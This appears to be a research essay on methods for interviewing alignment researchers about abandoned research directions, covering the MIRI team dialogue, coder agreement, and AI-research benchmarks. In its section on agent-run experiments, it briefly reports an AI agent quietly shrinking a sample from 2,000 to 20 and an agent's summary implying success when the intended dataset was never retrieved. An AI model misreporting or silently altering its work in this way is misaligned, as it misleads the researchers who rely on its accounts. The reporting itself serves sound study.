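The explanations could change within minutes. A chemist whom Gilbert and Mulkay call Wisbech had proposed a theory that partly resembled the chemiosmotic theory, whose originator they call Spencer. Wisbech described Spencer as naive and ignorant of thermodynamics when discussing where the theories differed, but when discussing what they shared, he said that Spencer's experiments had shown the ideas to be basically correct and that the people who resisted them were protecting their status. Another biochemist, on a question then unresolved, was ready to say that the critics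 had rushed their experiments if Spencer proved right, and that Spencer's intuition had misled him if he proved wrong.

Someone who has pivoted is an awkward case because the person who was wrong is their own earlier self. Gilbert and Mulkay's pattern suggests that such a person will explain the new view by results and the old one by mood or fashion. The remark "we really wanted SAEs to win!", from the team that tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks, is an explanation of this kind, and it may well be accurate. An interviewer can reverse the pattern by asking two questions:

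- What was the best evidence for the old method at the time you dropped it?
- Apart from the evidence, what made the new one attractive?

Gilbert and Mulkay concluded, more radically, that such interviews could not reveal why scientists acted as they did, and that sociologists should study how scientists talk instead. An analyst who believed every account would have to conclude that nearly everyone in the field was incompetent. But analysts have no independent way to separate biased speakers from unbiased ones, and even a single speaker's statements conflict. If Gilbert and Mulkay are right, critical decision interviews would fail at their purpose and show only how alignment researchers tell stories about their decisions.

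In *Talking History*, the historian Shapin (1984) agreed that scientists speak differently in papers, notebooks, speeches and interviews, and that no single setting gives direct access to what happened. But he argued that historians already compare these versions with each other and with what people did, rather than simply believing the one they hear most often. He also pointed out that Gilbert and Mulkay interpret too, since they have to decide whether a passage counts as talk about evidence or about personalities.

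Shapin's argument is stronger for critical decision interviews because the variation is itself evidence. If a researcher gives one reason in a paper and another in private, the interviewer learns something about which reasons the field accepts, even if neither was the real one. Cues are also easier to compare than motives, because whether a plot existed that week is a matter of fact. Gilbert and Mulkay's objection still applies to rationales, particularly a researcher's claim to have followed the evidence when others had not.

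Some accounts hardly vary over time. Atkinson and Sampson (2019), in *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, compared interviews with five members of a genetics group just after they helped find the gene for a muscle disease and again fifteen years later. Some episodes came back in almost the same terms. The leader's favourite was about a stroke of luck. An American oil millionaire with the disease had offered to fund research, and the group learned at a conference that its application named the wrong chromosome, then rushed home and corrected it just before posting. Atkinson and Sampson insist that the similarity is not evidence about accuracy. It does show that people don't invent every story for the interviewer. An interviewer could ask whether the researcher has told a story in public before and, if so, start by asking about the day before the story begins.

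### One stalled project in several versions

Alignment research has an unusually open example of colleagues disagreeing about the same failure. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), a public dialogue, describes a year on a small team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, loosely mentored the team, meeting with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new situations when its alignment does not. They then moved on to idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. They repeatedly took up problems, found them intractable or irrelevant, and abandoned them after a few days to a few months.

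Kwa was disappointed with the results. Around March 2023, Kwa realised that the project was producing too few concrete problems and went part-time. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual way of doing research and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares became visibly upset when he thought someone was mistaken, and Kwa thought this had taught the team to voice less disagreement.

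Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, called the experience strongly positive, though a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. He found Kwa's complaint odd because learning to turn vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of why they were there. Peter Barnett placed himself somewhere between Kwa and Gillen. He thought the team had often lost months on things Soares didn't consider promising. He also remembered the original aim as understanding the sharp left turn, and said Soares later seemed to think it had been about cognition from the beginning.

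Soares replied after skimming the dialogue, and warned that he might be misremembering after a year. He recalled that Vivek Hebbar, a member of the team, had asked him to mentor the group. Soares had offered money but was reluctant to give much personal attention, and they settled for a little of his attention. Without that context, he wrote, the arrangement's flaws would look like "unforced errors".

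This reply excuses Soares, but that doesn't make it false. Kwa, who complained, also says Soares had warned that his time would be limited. A detail that helps the other side deserves extra weight, as does an admission that reflects badly on the speaker, such as Kwa's about inexperience. The two also agree surprisingly well about Kwa's side projects, with both recalling that Soares said he didn't see the relevance but Kwa could go ahead. They mostly dispute who was responsible for the choice, and more questions about the conversation might not settle that.

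Some of the other disagreement may come from timing. Kwa worked full-time until March, and Gillen arrived in May. Both Gillen and Barnett thought the mentoring improved later. An interviewer with a timeline would notice this and ask each of them about the same month.

The dialogue is much more informative about general verdicts than about particular decisions. The one fairly full example of a decision comes from Gillen, who was trying to design a simple agent that could learn about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this created a new problem, because the agent then had to model its own future planning. Barnett's objection is a cue that changed the course of the work. Kwa says the team learned very little from the directions it abandoned. A critical decision interviewer would pick one of those directions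 and ask what someone had noticed just before the team gave it up.

Kwa's reasons for leaving this kind of work are harder to date. In the dialogue, Kwa argues that theory is probably not what holds alignment back, with examples from physics and biology. Kwa later added a note that a reader's comment had changed his mind about one example, Einstein's discovery of relativity. For each reason, the interviewer could ask whether Kwa would have stayed on the project full-time if that reason had turned out to be wrong in March 2023. Arguments that Kwa thought of only afterwards belong in the column for rationales.

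### What people in a small field can't easily say

Few researchers will do what Kwa did and criticise someone well known under their own names, in a field where they keep meeting the same colleagues, employers and funders. According to the moderator's note on *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* (2023), other people then added their own bad experiences with Soares, and Kwa felt that this distracted from the points about research.

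Confidentiality also distorts accounts. The MIRI team could not share Soares's ideas without his approval, and it was often unclear whether a new idea derived from one of his. Kwa says this discouraged the team from sharing anything. A researcher in that position may give a harmless reason for a pivot when the real one is secret. Interviewers should make it easy to say "there is a reason I can't give", and leave that cell of the table blank.

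Interviewees also face pressure from employers and funders. Someone at a company that has publicly endorsed a safety method will find it awkward to say that the method never worked, and someone applying for a grant has a reason to describe the last project as a planned step towards the next. After a method falls out of favour, people gain status from having doubted it early, so they may say their doubts began earlier than they did.

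### Directions that nobody chose

John Wentworth, one of the researchers Conjecture interviewed about their methods, offers a rival explanation in which individual decisions matter much less. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he argues that most of the field works on what is easy and not on what might decide whether humanity survives. The main reason he gives is selection. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue so that a person can judge between them, and produces small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his topic matters. (Wentworth grants that the easy topics could turn out to be the right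 ones.)

Invented figures show how strong this effect could be. If 100 people start on a hard problem and 80% of them leave each year, 4 remain after two years. If 100 start on an easy one and 20% leave each year, 64 remain. This difference could arise without anyone misremembering or justifying anything. Alice and Bob could both give honest accounts, and the interviewer would still not learn why the field looks as it does. To find that out, a researcher would have to count the people who entered and left each direction and look at which proposals funders turned down.

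An interviewer who recruits only current alignment researchers would also meet 16 people from the easy problem for every one from the hard problem. Interviews with people who left would correct some of this imbalance. They could also establish whether the pressure that Wentworth describes reached anyone, including whether Bob ever considered the harder problem and whether a funder's reaction came up when Alice decided to move. Selection does not push everyone the same way. Kwa's plan after MIRI was to find projects with better feedback, which looks much like Alice's choice, but Gillen intended to keep working on the vague problems because he thought others were neglecting them.

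Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything. He also describes a third researcher, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start and turns back to something easier within seconds. Her reasons come later, and if someone argues her out of one, she finds another. An interview would probably miss a thought that brief, since people have trouble recalling what they barely attended to. This part of the theory is also hard to refute, because any reason Carol gives can count as a rationalisation. Weeks of notes on the hard problem, written before she left it, would count against Wentworth's view.

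His argument follows the pattern that Gilbert and Mulkay found among the biochemists. In his account, people who do the work he values see real ways to make progress on the problem, while the others follow funding, friends and a reflex to look away. He acknowledges that he is speculating about other people's motives and that they would call it unfair. He may still be right, but an interviewer who started from his theory would be tempted to hear every answer as an excuse.

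### What might help

Anonymity makes it safer to criticise an employer or a mentor, though it doesn't stop people from justifying their decisions to themselves. It is also difficult to provide in alignment. Only one person on the original MIRI team had a master's degree in physics, so quoting "a team member with a physics background" would identify him. Changing such details helps, but then readers can't check the account against the public record. As a compromise, the interviewer could name people for events that are already public and leave their opinions unattributed. Interviewees could also approve quotations before publication, provided that the interviewer keeps a private record of what they softened.

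Interviewing colleagues separately seems more useful. In the MIRI dialogue, Kwa spoke first, and the others described their experience by how far they agreed with him. Interviewed separately, Barnett might have given an account that wasn't a midpoint. Colleagues who didn't choose a direction may also have less to defend. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support, in a working organisation, for the idea that escalation falls when someone other than the original decision-maker makes the later decisions. But Staw's experiment has replicated poorly, so it would be rash to treat a colleague as neutral, and a whole team can agree on a flattering story.

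People who stayed with a method know things that those who left have reasons to forget, such as a promising result from the month before the others gave up. For sparse autoencoders, the interviewer could ask researchers who still use them and members of the Google DeepMind team to describe the other side's best evidence. An interviewee who can describe only the other side's motives, and not its evidence, is probably giving the kind of account that Gilbert and Mulkay collected.

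Questions about costs may get past a polished story because they ask for facts and don't ask anyone to confess a motive:

- Who lost a paper, a job offer or a promised collaboration when the work stopped?
- What would you have lost if it had continued?
- Whom did you find it hardest to tell, and what did you say?

The answers would not prove that a cost influenced the decision, and asking directly whether it did could lead interviewees to say yes when it hadn't, as with the power saw.

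## Checking the accounts and testing the cues

A good interview still leaves two things open: whether the account is true, and whether its cues would help anybody else. Suppose a researcher says that a wobble in the training curve made the team give up on a method. The researcher may well have stopped because of the wobble, even if wobbles have nothing to do with whether a method works. Or the memory may be false, and wobbles may still be a good warning sign. Dated records can help to show whether the account is true, but only an experiment with other people and other projects can show whether the cue is useful. (Interviewing the same person again months later tests only whether the account is stable.)

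### Checking an account against dated records

Most research projects leave behind messages, experiment logs, drafts, code history and sometimes written forecasts. An interviewer can use these to prompt a researcher's memory or to check it afterwards.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of writing sessions as interview prompts. Nineteen people each wrote a short opinion piece about whether social media is good for society, while an AI assistant suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to take either a positive or a critical line. Straight afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session during a 30 to 45 minute interview. The replay showed the text, the cursor and every suggestion as they had originally appeared. The interviewer paused it at important moments and asked questions such as "What were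 you planning to write here?"

The writers could look back over their sessions, so they didn't have to remember what had been on the screen. One, who had planned to focus on the benefits of social media, reviewed the session and acknowledged that the suggestions had been geared towards fake news, harassment and mental health. Yet the writers generally felt in full control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One denied having been influenced because they had rejected some suggestions.

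That confidence was probably misplaced. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with different participants. Those with a critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying than people who had no assistant, and those with a positive one wrote more about global connections. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves. Some of that link may run the other way, since the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. The differences between the groups are better evidence of influence, though they can't show that the assistant swayed any particular one of the 19 interviewees.

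So a replay can establish what a person saw and when, but not what moved them. The same is true of an experiment log.

A research project that lasts months can't be replayed in an interview. The sociologists Jochen Gläser and Grit Laudel have used a coarser prompt, a map of a scientist's publications that links papers citing the same literature, so that research topics appear as clusters. The scientist can look at the map during the interview and explain how one topic led to another. The map is better suited to studying a whole career than a single decision. It also leaves out any direction that produced no publications, so a study of abandoned directions would need a map of experiments instead.

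A diary written at the time comes closer to what an interviewer needs. *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, by Kwa and Garriga-Alonso, is one from November 2023, with dated entries by Kwa, who had been on the MIRI team, and questions from a colleague. In one entry, Kwa describes displaying the moves of a network trained to play on a Go board and finding that it was doing something trivial, moving into one of two corners. Kwa regretted not checking earlier, since the work so far had taken about 14 days. Kwa wrote that the discovery "doesn't kill this project", because the next training run could forbid such moves, but still put the project aside that day. Kwa then started on a method for studying the internal parts of networks, which looked like two days' work plus an unknown amount of testing.

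Suppose that an interviewer asked Kwa about this now. The statements in the table are invented, but the entry is real.

| Invented statement | What the entry contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "I worked on it for about two weeks before I looked at the moves." | An estimate of about 14 days | Supported |
| "The corner moves finished the project off." | The opposite view, with a plan for the next training run | Contradicted |
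| "I was already getting bored with it." | Nothing either way | Unverifiable |

Asking about the contradiction is more useful than treating it as proof of an error. The question is why Kwa started something else that day if one more training run could have fixed the problem. The entry contains the cue and the decision but doesn't show whether one led to the other. Kwa might have wanted a rest from the project or promised the other work to somebody.

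The journal also contains a gap that a reader might have mistaken for abandonment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso asked what had happened to some experiments on regressional Goodhart, the problem that choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Kwa replied that the work was still active, and that proving a result about a harder case first would make it easier to choose a convincing demonstration.

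A missing record should count against a statement only if the person would normally have left one. If a researcher who posts every result in a team channel claims to have seen a bad result in March, the lack of a post about it that month is a reason for doubt. A missing record means very little if the researcher looks at plots alone and rarely writes anything down. The interviewer therefore needs to ask about these habits before checking any statements.

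Records have weaknesses too. Code history gives the date when someone saved a change, which may be days after they thought of it. A message to a manager may justify a choice as much as an interview answer does. Researchers who search their own messages for evidence of early doubts will tend to find some and stop looking, so it would be better for a colleague to do the search or for the interviewer to choose the search terms. A company that won't let outsiders read its messages might still let an employee confirm dates.

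The totals can also mislead. Suppose an interview contains 40 statements, of which the records support 20, contradict 5 and leave 15 open. The records support 80% of the statements that could be checked, but the rate may be lower for the other 15, which will mostly be about reasons. Reasons leave few traces, and people are worst at reporting them. A study should give separate counts for events, for things the person noticed and for reasons.

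### When an AI agent ran the experiments

AI agents now run many experiments, and they record much more than people do. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents jobs lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out afterwards what the agent had chosen and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of the intended 2,000.

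The team then built Atlas, which displays an agent's run as a tree with branches for the directions it pursued, postponed and rejected. In a test, 14 researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat transcript. Their median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.8 with the transcript. The transcripts also contained the postponed and rejected directions, but people struggled to find them. Suh and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the runs, so the study doesn't show whether Atlas helped them judge runs more accurately.

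A dated list of rejected options, with reasons, is close to what a critical decision interviewer spends two hours trying to get from a person. However, the agent made these lists partly because some of the prompts told it to name two or three postponed directions, with a reason for each, unless only one path was plausible. The runs had 22 postponed options on average, and the agent may have listed some of them only to comply. An agent without such instructions might record far fewer.

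During a week of free use by six people, two looked for the reasoning behind a branching decision, but the tree showed only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues propose also recording the criteria behind each choice. An agent's stated reason, like a person's, may differ from whatever produced the choice.

The larger gap is in knowing what people noticed. A log can prove that a plot existed at three in the morning, but the plot was a cue only if someone opened the file and saw it. Of the 14 researchers in the test, 13 said they usually skim an agent's output and concentrate on what looks important, and seven said they get more than they can review completely. One user had gathered from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset. If that person had changed direction after reading only the summary, the real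 cue would have been an apparent success, and an analyst working from the log would have looked for the explanation in the wrong place.

So an interviewer studying a project from 2026 can spend less time establishing what ran and when, and more on the researcher's contact with it:

- Which outputs did you open that morning, and which did you leave?
- What did you think the result showed before you read the details?
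- Why did you give the agent that goal and not a narrower one?
- Was there a direction it had ruled out that you wanted to reopen?

### Do two people sort the statements the same way?

Before anyone can check or count cues, they have to decide which statements are cues. If that decision depends on who reads the transcript, the results will too. Researchers usually test for this by having two people label the same statements independently.

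Suppose that two coders each read 100 statements and label each one "cue" or "not a cue". They agree on 70, which sounds respectable.

| | Coder B: cue | Coder B: not a cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: cue** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Coder A: not a cue** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

But each coder calls 55 of the statements cues, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Both would say "cue" on 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the statements, and both would say "not a cue" on 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. That makes 50.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders get from chance towards perfect agreement:

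kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495 ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these coders' agreement is less than halfway between the two. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 100 statements, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

Kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree, because it depends on how common each label is. If each coder called 90 of 100 statements cues and they agreed on 86, kappa would be only 0.22, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. It is therefore worth publishing the whole table along with kappa.

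The 30 disagreements are the most useful part of the exercise. Many would probably be about statements like "the numbers were bad by then", which one coder reads as something the researcher saw at the time and the other as a later justification. The coders could agree on a rule, for example that a cue must refer to a particular observation at a particular time. They should then test it on statements from interviews they haven't discussed. If they relabel the same 100 statements, they will agree more simply because they remember the discussion. Even a high kappa wouldn't show that the labels are right, since two coders from the same laboratory may share a mistaken idea of what a cue looks like.

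An AI model can do some of this work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Field read the transcripts and developed the themes alone. For questions with a few possible answers, such as whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research, the team gave Claude each anonymised transcript in a separate session. In their example prompt, they told Claude to copy out every relevant quotation, choose a code from 0 to 3, with 0 for no clear position, and note whether the person had stated the view or only implied it.

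Asking for quotations is a good idea because a person can quickly check that they appear in the transcript and support the code. But Field and colleagues did not calculate agreement between coders, which they name as a limitation. The prompt also told Claude what kind of organisation each participant worked for. One of the study's main findings is a divide between company researchers and academics, and Claude may have interpreted vague remarks to fit the participant's type of employer. The effect may be small, but it would have been easy to leave this information out of the prompt.

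Separating cues from rationales is harder than deciding whether someone expects a public release, so a critical decision study should not rely on a model as the only coder. A person could label every statement, and a model could label them too, without being given the employer, the project's outcome or the person's labels. The team could calculate kappa between the two sets of labels, then have a second person label a sample, since the model and the first person might agree for reasons that another reader would reject.

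Privacy limits how far outsiders can check interview accounts. Field and colleagues told participants that the team would delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research ended. Deletion protects people who talk about their employers, but it prevents anyone from recoding the interviews later. Researchers planning a critical decision study have to decide before the first interview whether to keep transcripts, because consent forms are hard to change afterwards.

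### Testing whether the cues help anyone

Even if the interviews produce a list of 20 cues that several researchers reported and that the records support, the list may be worthless, because experienced people can share a habit that doesn't work. Yan and colleagues could use Codex's competition scores to measure the value of their planning prompt, but most research decisions have no such score.

A test could use finished projects. For each one, the testers would assemble what the team had on a particular day (the plots, results, plan and time remaining) and leave out anything from after that day. Judges who don't know the project would read this material. Half of them would also get the list of cues, and the other half would get published advice of the same length. The LessWrong page on research taste links to plenty of suitable advice, such as *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research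 projects* and Ethan Perez's *How I select alignment research projects*.

Comparing the list with no advice at all would be too easy a test. Kwa's experience suggests the cue "two weeks in, and I haven't looked at what the network does". It's a good cue, but the same page links to a post called *Touch reality as soon as possible*, and a judge who had read that might look anyway. If judges given the list and judges given that kind of general advice do equally well, the interviews may have been accurate and still have added nothing.

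The cues must also come from different projects than the packages. Otherwise a judge's list might describe the very plot in the package.

The first of each judge's two tasks would be to predict something the researchers can check in the records, such as whether a planned variation will close at least half of the gap to the baseline. The judge gives a probability, and the researchers score it by its squared difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A judge who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

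The judge also chooses whether to continue, change the method or stop. These choices are closer to what the interviews are about, but much harder to score because there is no obvious right answer.

One possible standard for the right answer is what the original researchers did next. Dani Roytburg and a co-author applied this standard to AI models in *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (July 2026). They took four alignment papers, hid every experiment except the main one, and asked seven models to guess the hidden ones, with up to 64 guesses per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, judged whether each guess matched a hidden experiment. It could have favoured its own guesses, though its scores gave no sign of this. At 64 guesses, the models together recovered all 8 hidden experiments from one paper, 10 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third and 2 of 7 from the last.

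That last paper was about models that become misaligned only in certain contexts. Most of its hidden experiments involved inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. None of the tested models made this connection. Their other suggestions were often sensible, such as reversing the trigger to see whether the effect followed it, but a suggestion scored nothing if the researchers had not run it. The test therefore measures a paper's predictability at least as much as a model's judgment, as Roytburg and the co-author acknowledge.

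Another problem with using papers as the standard for a study of abandoned directions is that they rarely include the experiments a team tried and dropped. A judge who proposed one of those experiments would score zero even though they had thought exactly like the team.

In a test that resembles giving a judge a cue, Roytburg and the co-author also revealed one of the inoculation experiments to three models and asked them to guess the rest. With this hint, all three could sometimes propose the most closely related experiment, in about one run in four, but none found the two least obvious ones in 35 runs. A list of cues from interviews might similarly help people a little with the next step but not with more distant ones.

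Prior knowledge can ruin either kind of test. The post first reported that two of the smaller models had memorised one of the papers. A commenter pointed out that one of those models had come out two months before the paper. Roytburg agreed that the check was poor and replaced it with one that asked models to name each paper's authors. The commenter thought it would be better to ask what a model remembered of the contents, but was more worried about the small samples. It is easier to ask human judges what they already know, but harder to find ones without prior knowledge. Nobody in alignment could now look at a package about sparse autoencoders from January 2025 without knowing how opinion changed. Disguising the method would remove information that a good judge needs, so unpublished projects are probably the best material.

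The other candidate for the right answer is what experts prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton used expert preferences in *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge alignment research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten alignment researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

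When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that person's discussion pair had the same preference 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that experienced researchers are right 77% of the time on the remaining 92 comparisons.

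"Right" here means agreeing with one confident colleague about a pair that the filters had selected for being clear. Nobody carried out the proposals, so experts could agree 77% of the time and still be wrong about which research would succeed. The benchmark also covers only plans for new projects, and it may take different skills to decide whether to drop a project after three bad weeks, when you have a plot to interpret and a colleague who believes in the work.

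The models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% when it reasoned for as long as it could and 48% when it reasoned briefly. With 92 comparisons, coin flips would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only Fable 5's 60% was above chance, and barely. Baig and colleagues' human figure of 77% is also uncertain, because it comes from just 85 comparisons, many of which share the same proposals. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but this benchmark is too small to show that a list of cues had improved anyone's judgment by five points.

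The recorded discussions are more encouraging for the interviews. Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality, in 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A list of cues can't do much about misreading or what people value, but it might help with expectations about facts, because a cue such as "probes like this break when the prompts change" is a claim about what usually happens.

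A list of cues might also make judges lazy. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past preferences, the models often fell back on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Judges could do the same, searching each package for the word "wobble" and stopping there. Asking them to write two sentences about each choice would reveal some of this.

Predictions should be the main result of the test. The judges' choices can show whether the list of cues changes what they would do, but the researchers should score those choices only for projects where somebody later tried the alternative. Comparing the choices with experts' preferences would be circular if the cues came from the same kind of expert.

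### What a study would cost

The table gives a rough budget for interviewing two people about each of 12 projects and then running a test with 24 judges and 10 packages from other projects. All the figures except the two-hour interview length are guesses.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees' time | 24 × 2 | 48 |
| Teams finding their records | 12 × 3 | 36 |
| Interviewer preparing for each project | 12 × 6 | 72 |
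| Interviewer conducting interviews | 24 × 2 | 48 |
| Checking statements against records | 24 × 4 | 96 |
| Correcting and coding transcripts | 24 × 8 | 192 |
| Second coder, for six transcripts | 6 × 5 | 30 |
| Building the frozen packages | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Judges' time | 24 × 4 | 96 |
| **Total** | | **678** |

About 180 of these hours would come from alignment researchers, as interviewees, record-finders or judges. The remaining 498 are about twelve and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. One published interview study took 51 hours with 31 people, or about an hour and 40 minutes each. That is close to the time allowed for interviews here, but it leaves no time for analysis. In this budget, analysis (coding and checking) takes 318 hours, compared with 96 for the interviews, counting both people in the room.

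The estimate of six hours of preparation applies to an interviewer who can already read the team's plots and papers. Someone new to machine learning would need weeks, while an experienced researcher could prepare in an afternoon but will usually have better-paid work to do. Judges need relevant knowledge too. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow area, because so many disagreements came from different expectations about particular techniques. Following that recommendation would make it harder to find judges who don't recognise the projects.

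Recruitment may be the hardest part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to a 40 to 60 minute interview about their opinions, and 25 agreed. At that rate, recruiting 24 interviewees would take about 175 invitations, but people in this study would also have to give twice the time, provide access to messages and talk honestly about something that went wrong. An organisation studying its own projects would get more volunteers, though they might be less frank.

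Even a test of this size could detect only a large effect. Twelve judges per group, with 10 packages each, would make 120 predictions per group. If the judges with published advice got 60% of yes-or-no predictions right, the judges with the cue list would need to get about 77% right for a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise to 70% would take about 350 predictions per group, and more in practice, because errors about the same project tend to be correlated. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would help somewhat, because they carry more information.

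Using AI models as judges would make thousands of predictions affordable. But in tests by Baig and colleagues, swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. A list of cues that helps a model also may not help a person.

A sensible start would be three projects and six interviews, which would take about 130 hours at the same rates, including a second coder's work on two transcripts. If the records confirm or contradict hardly any of the statements, or the coders can't agree on what counts as a cue, the packages aren't worth building.
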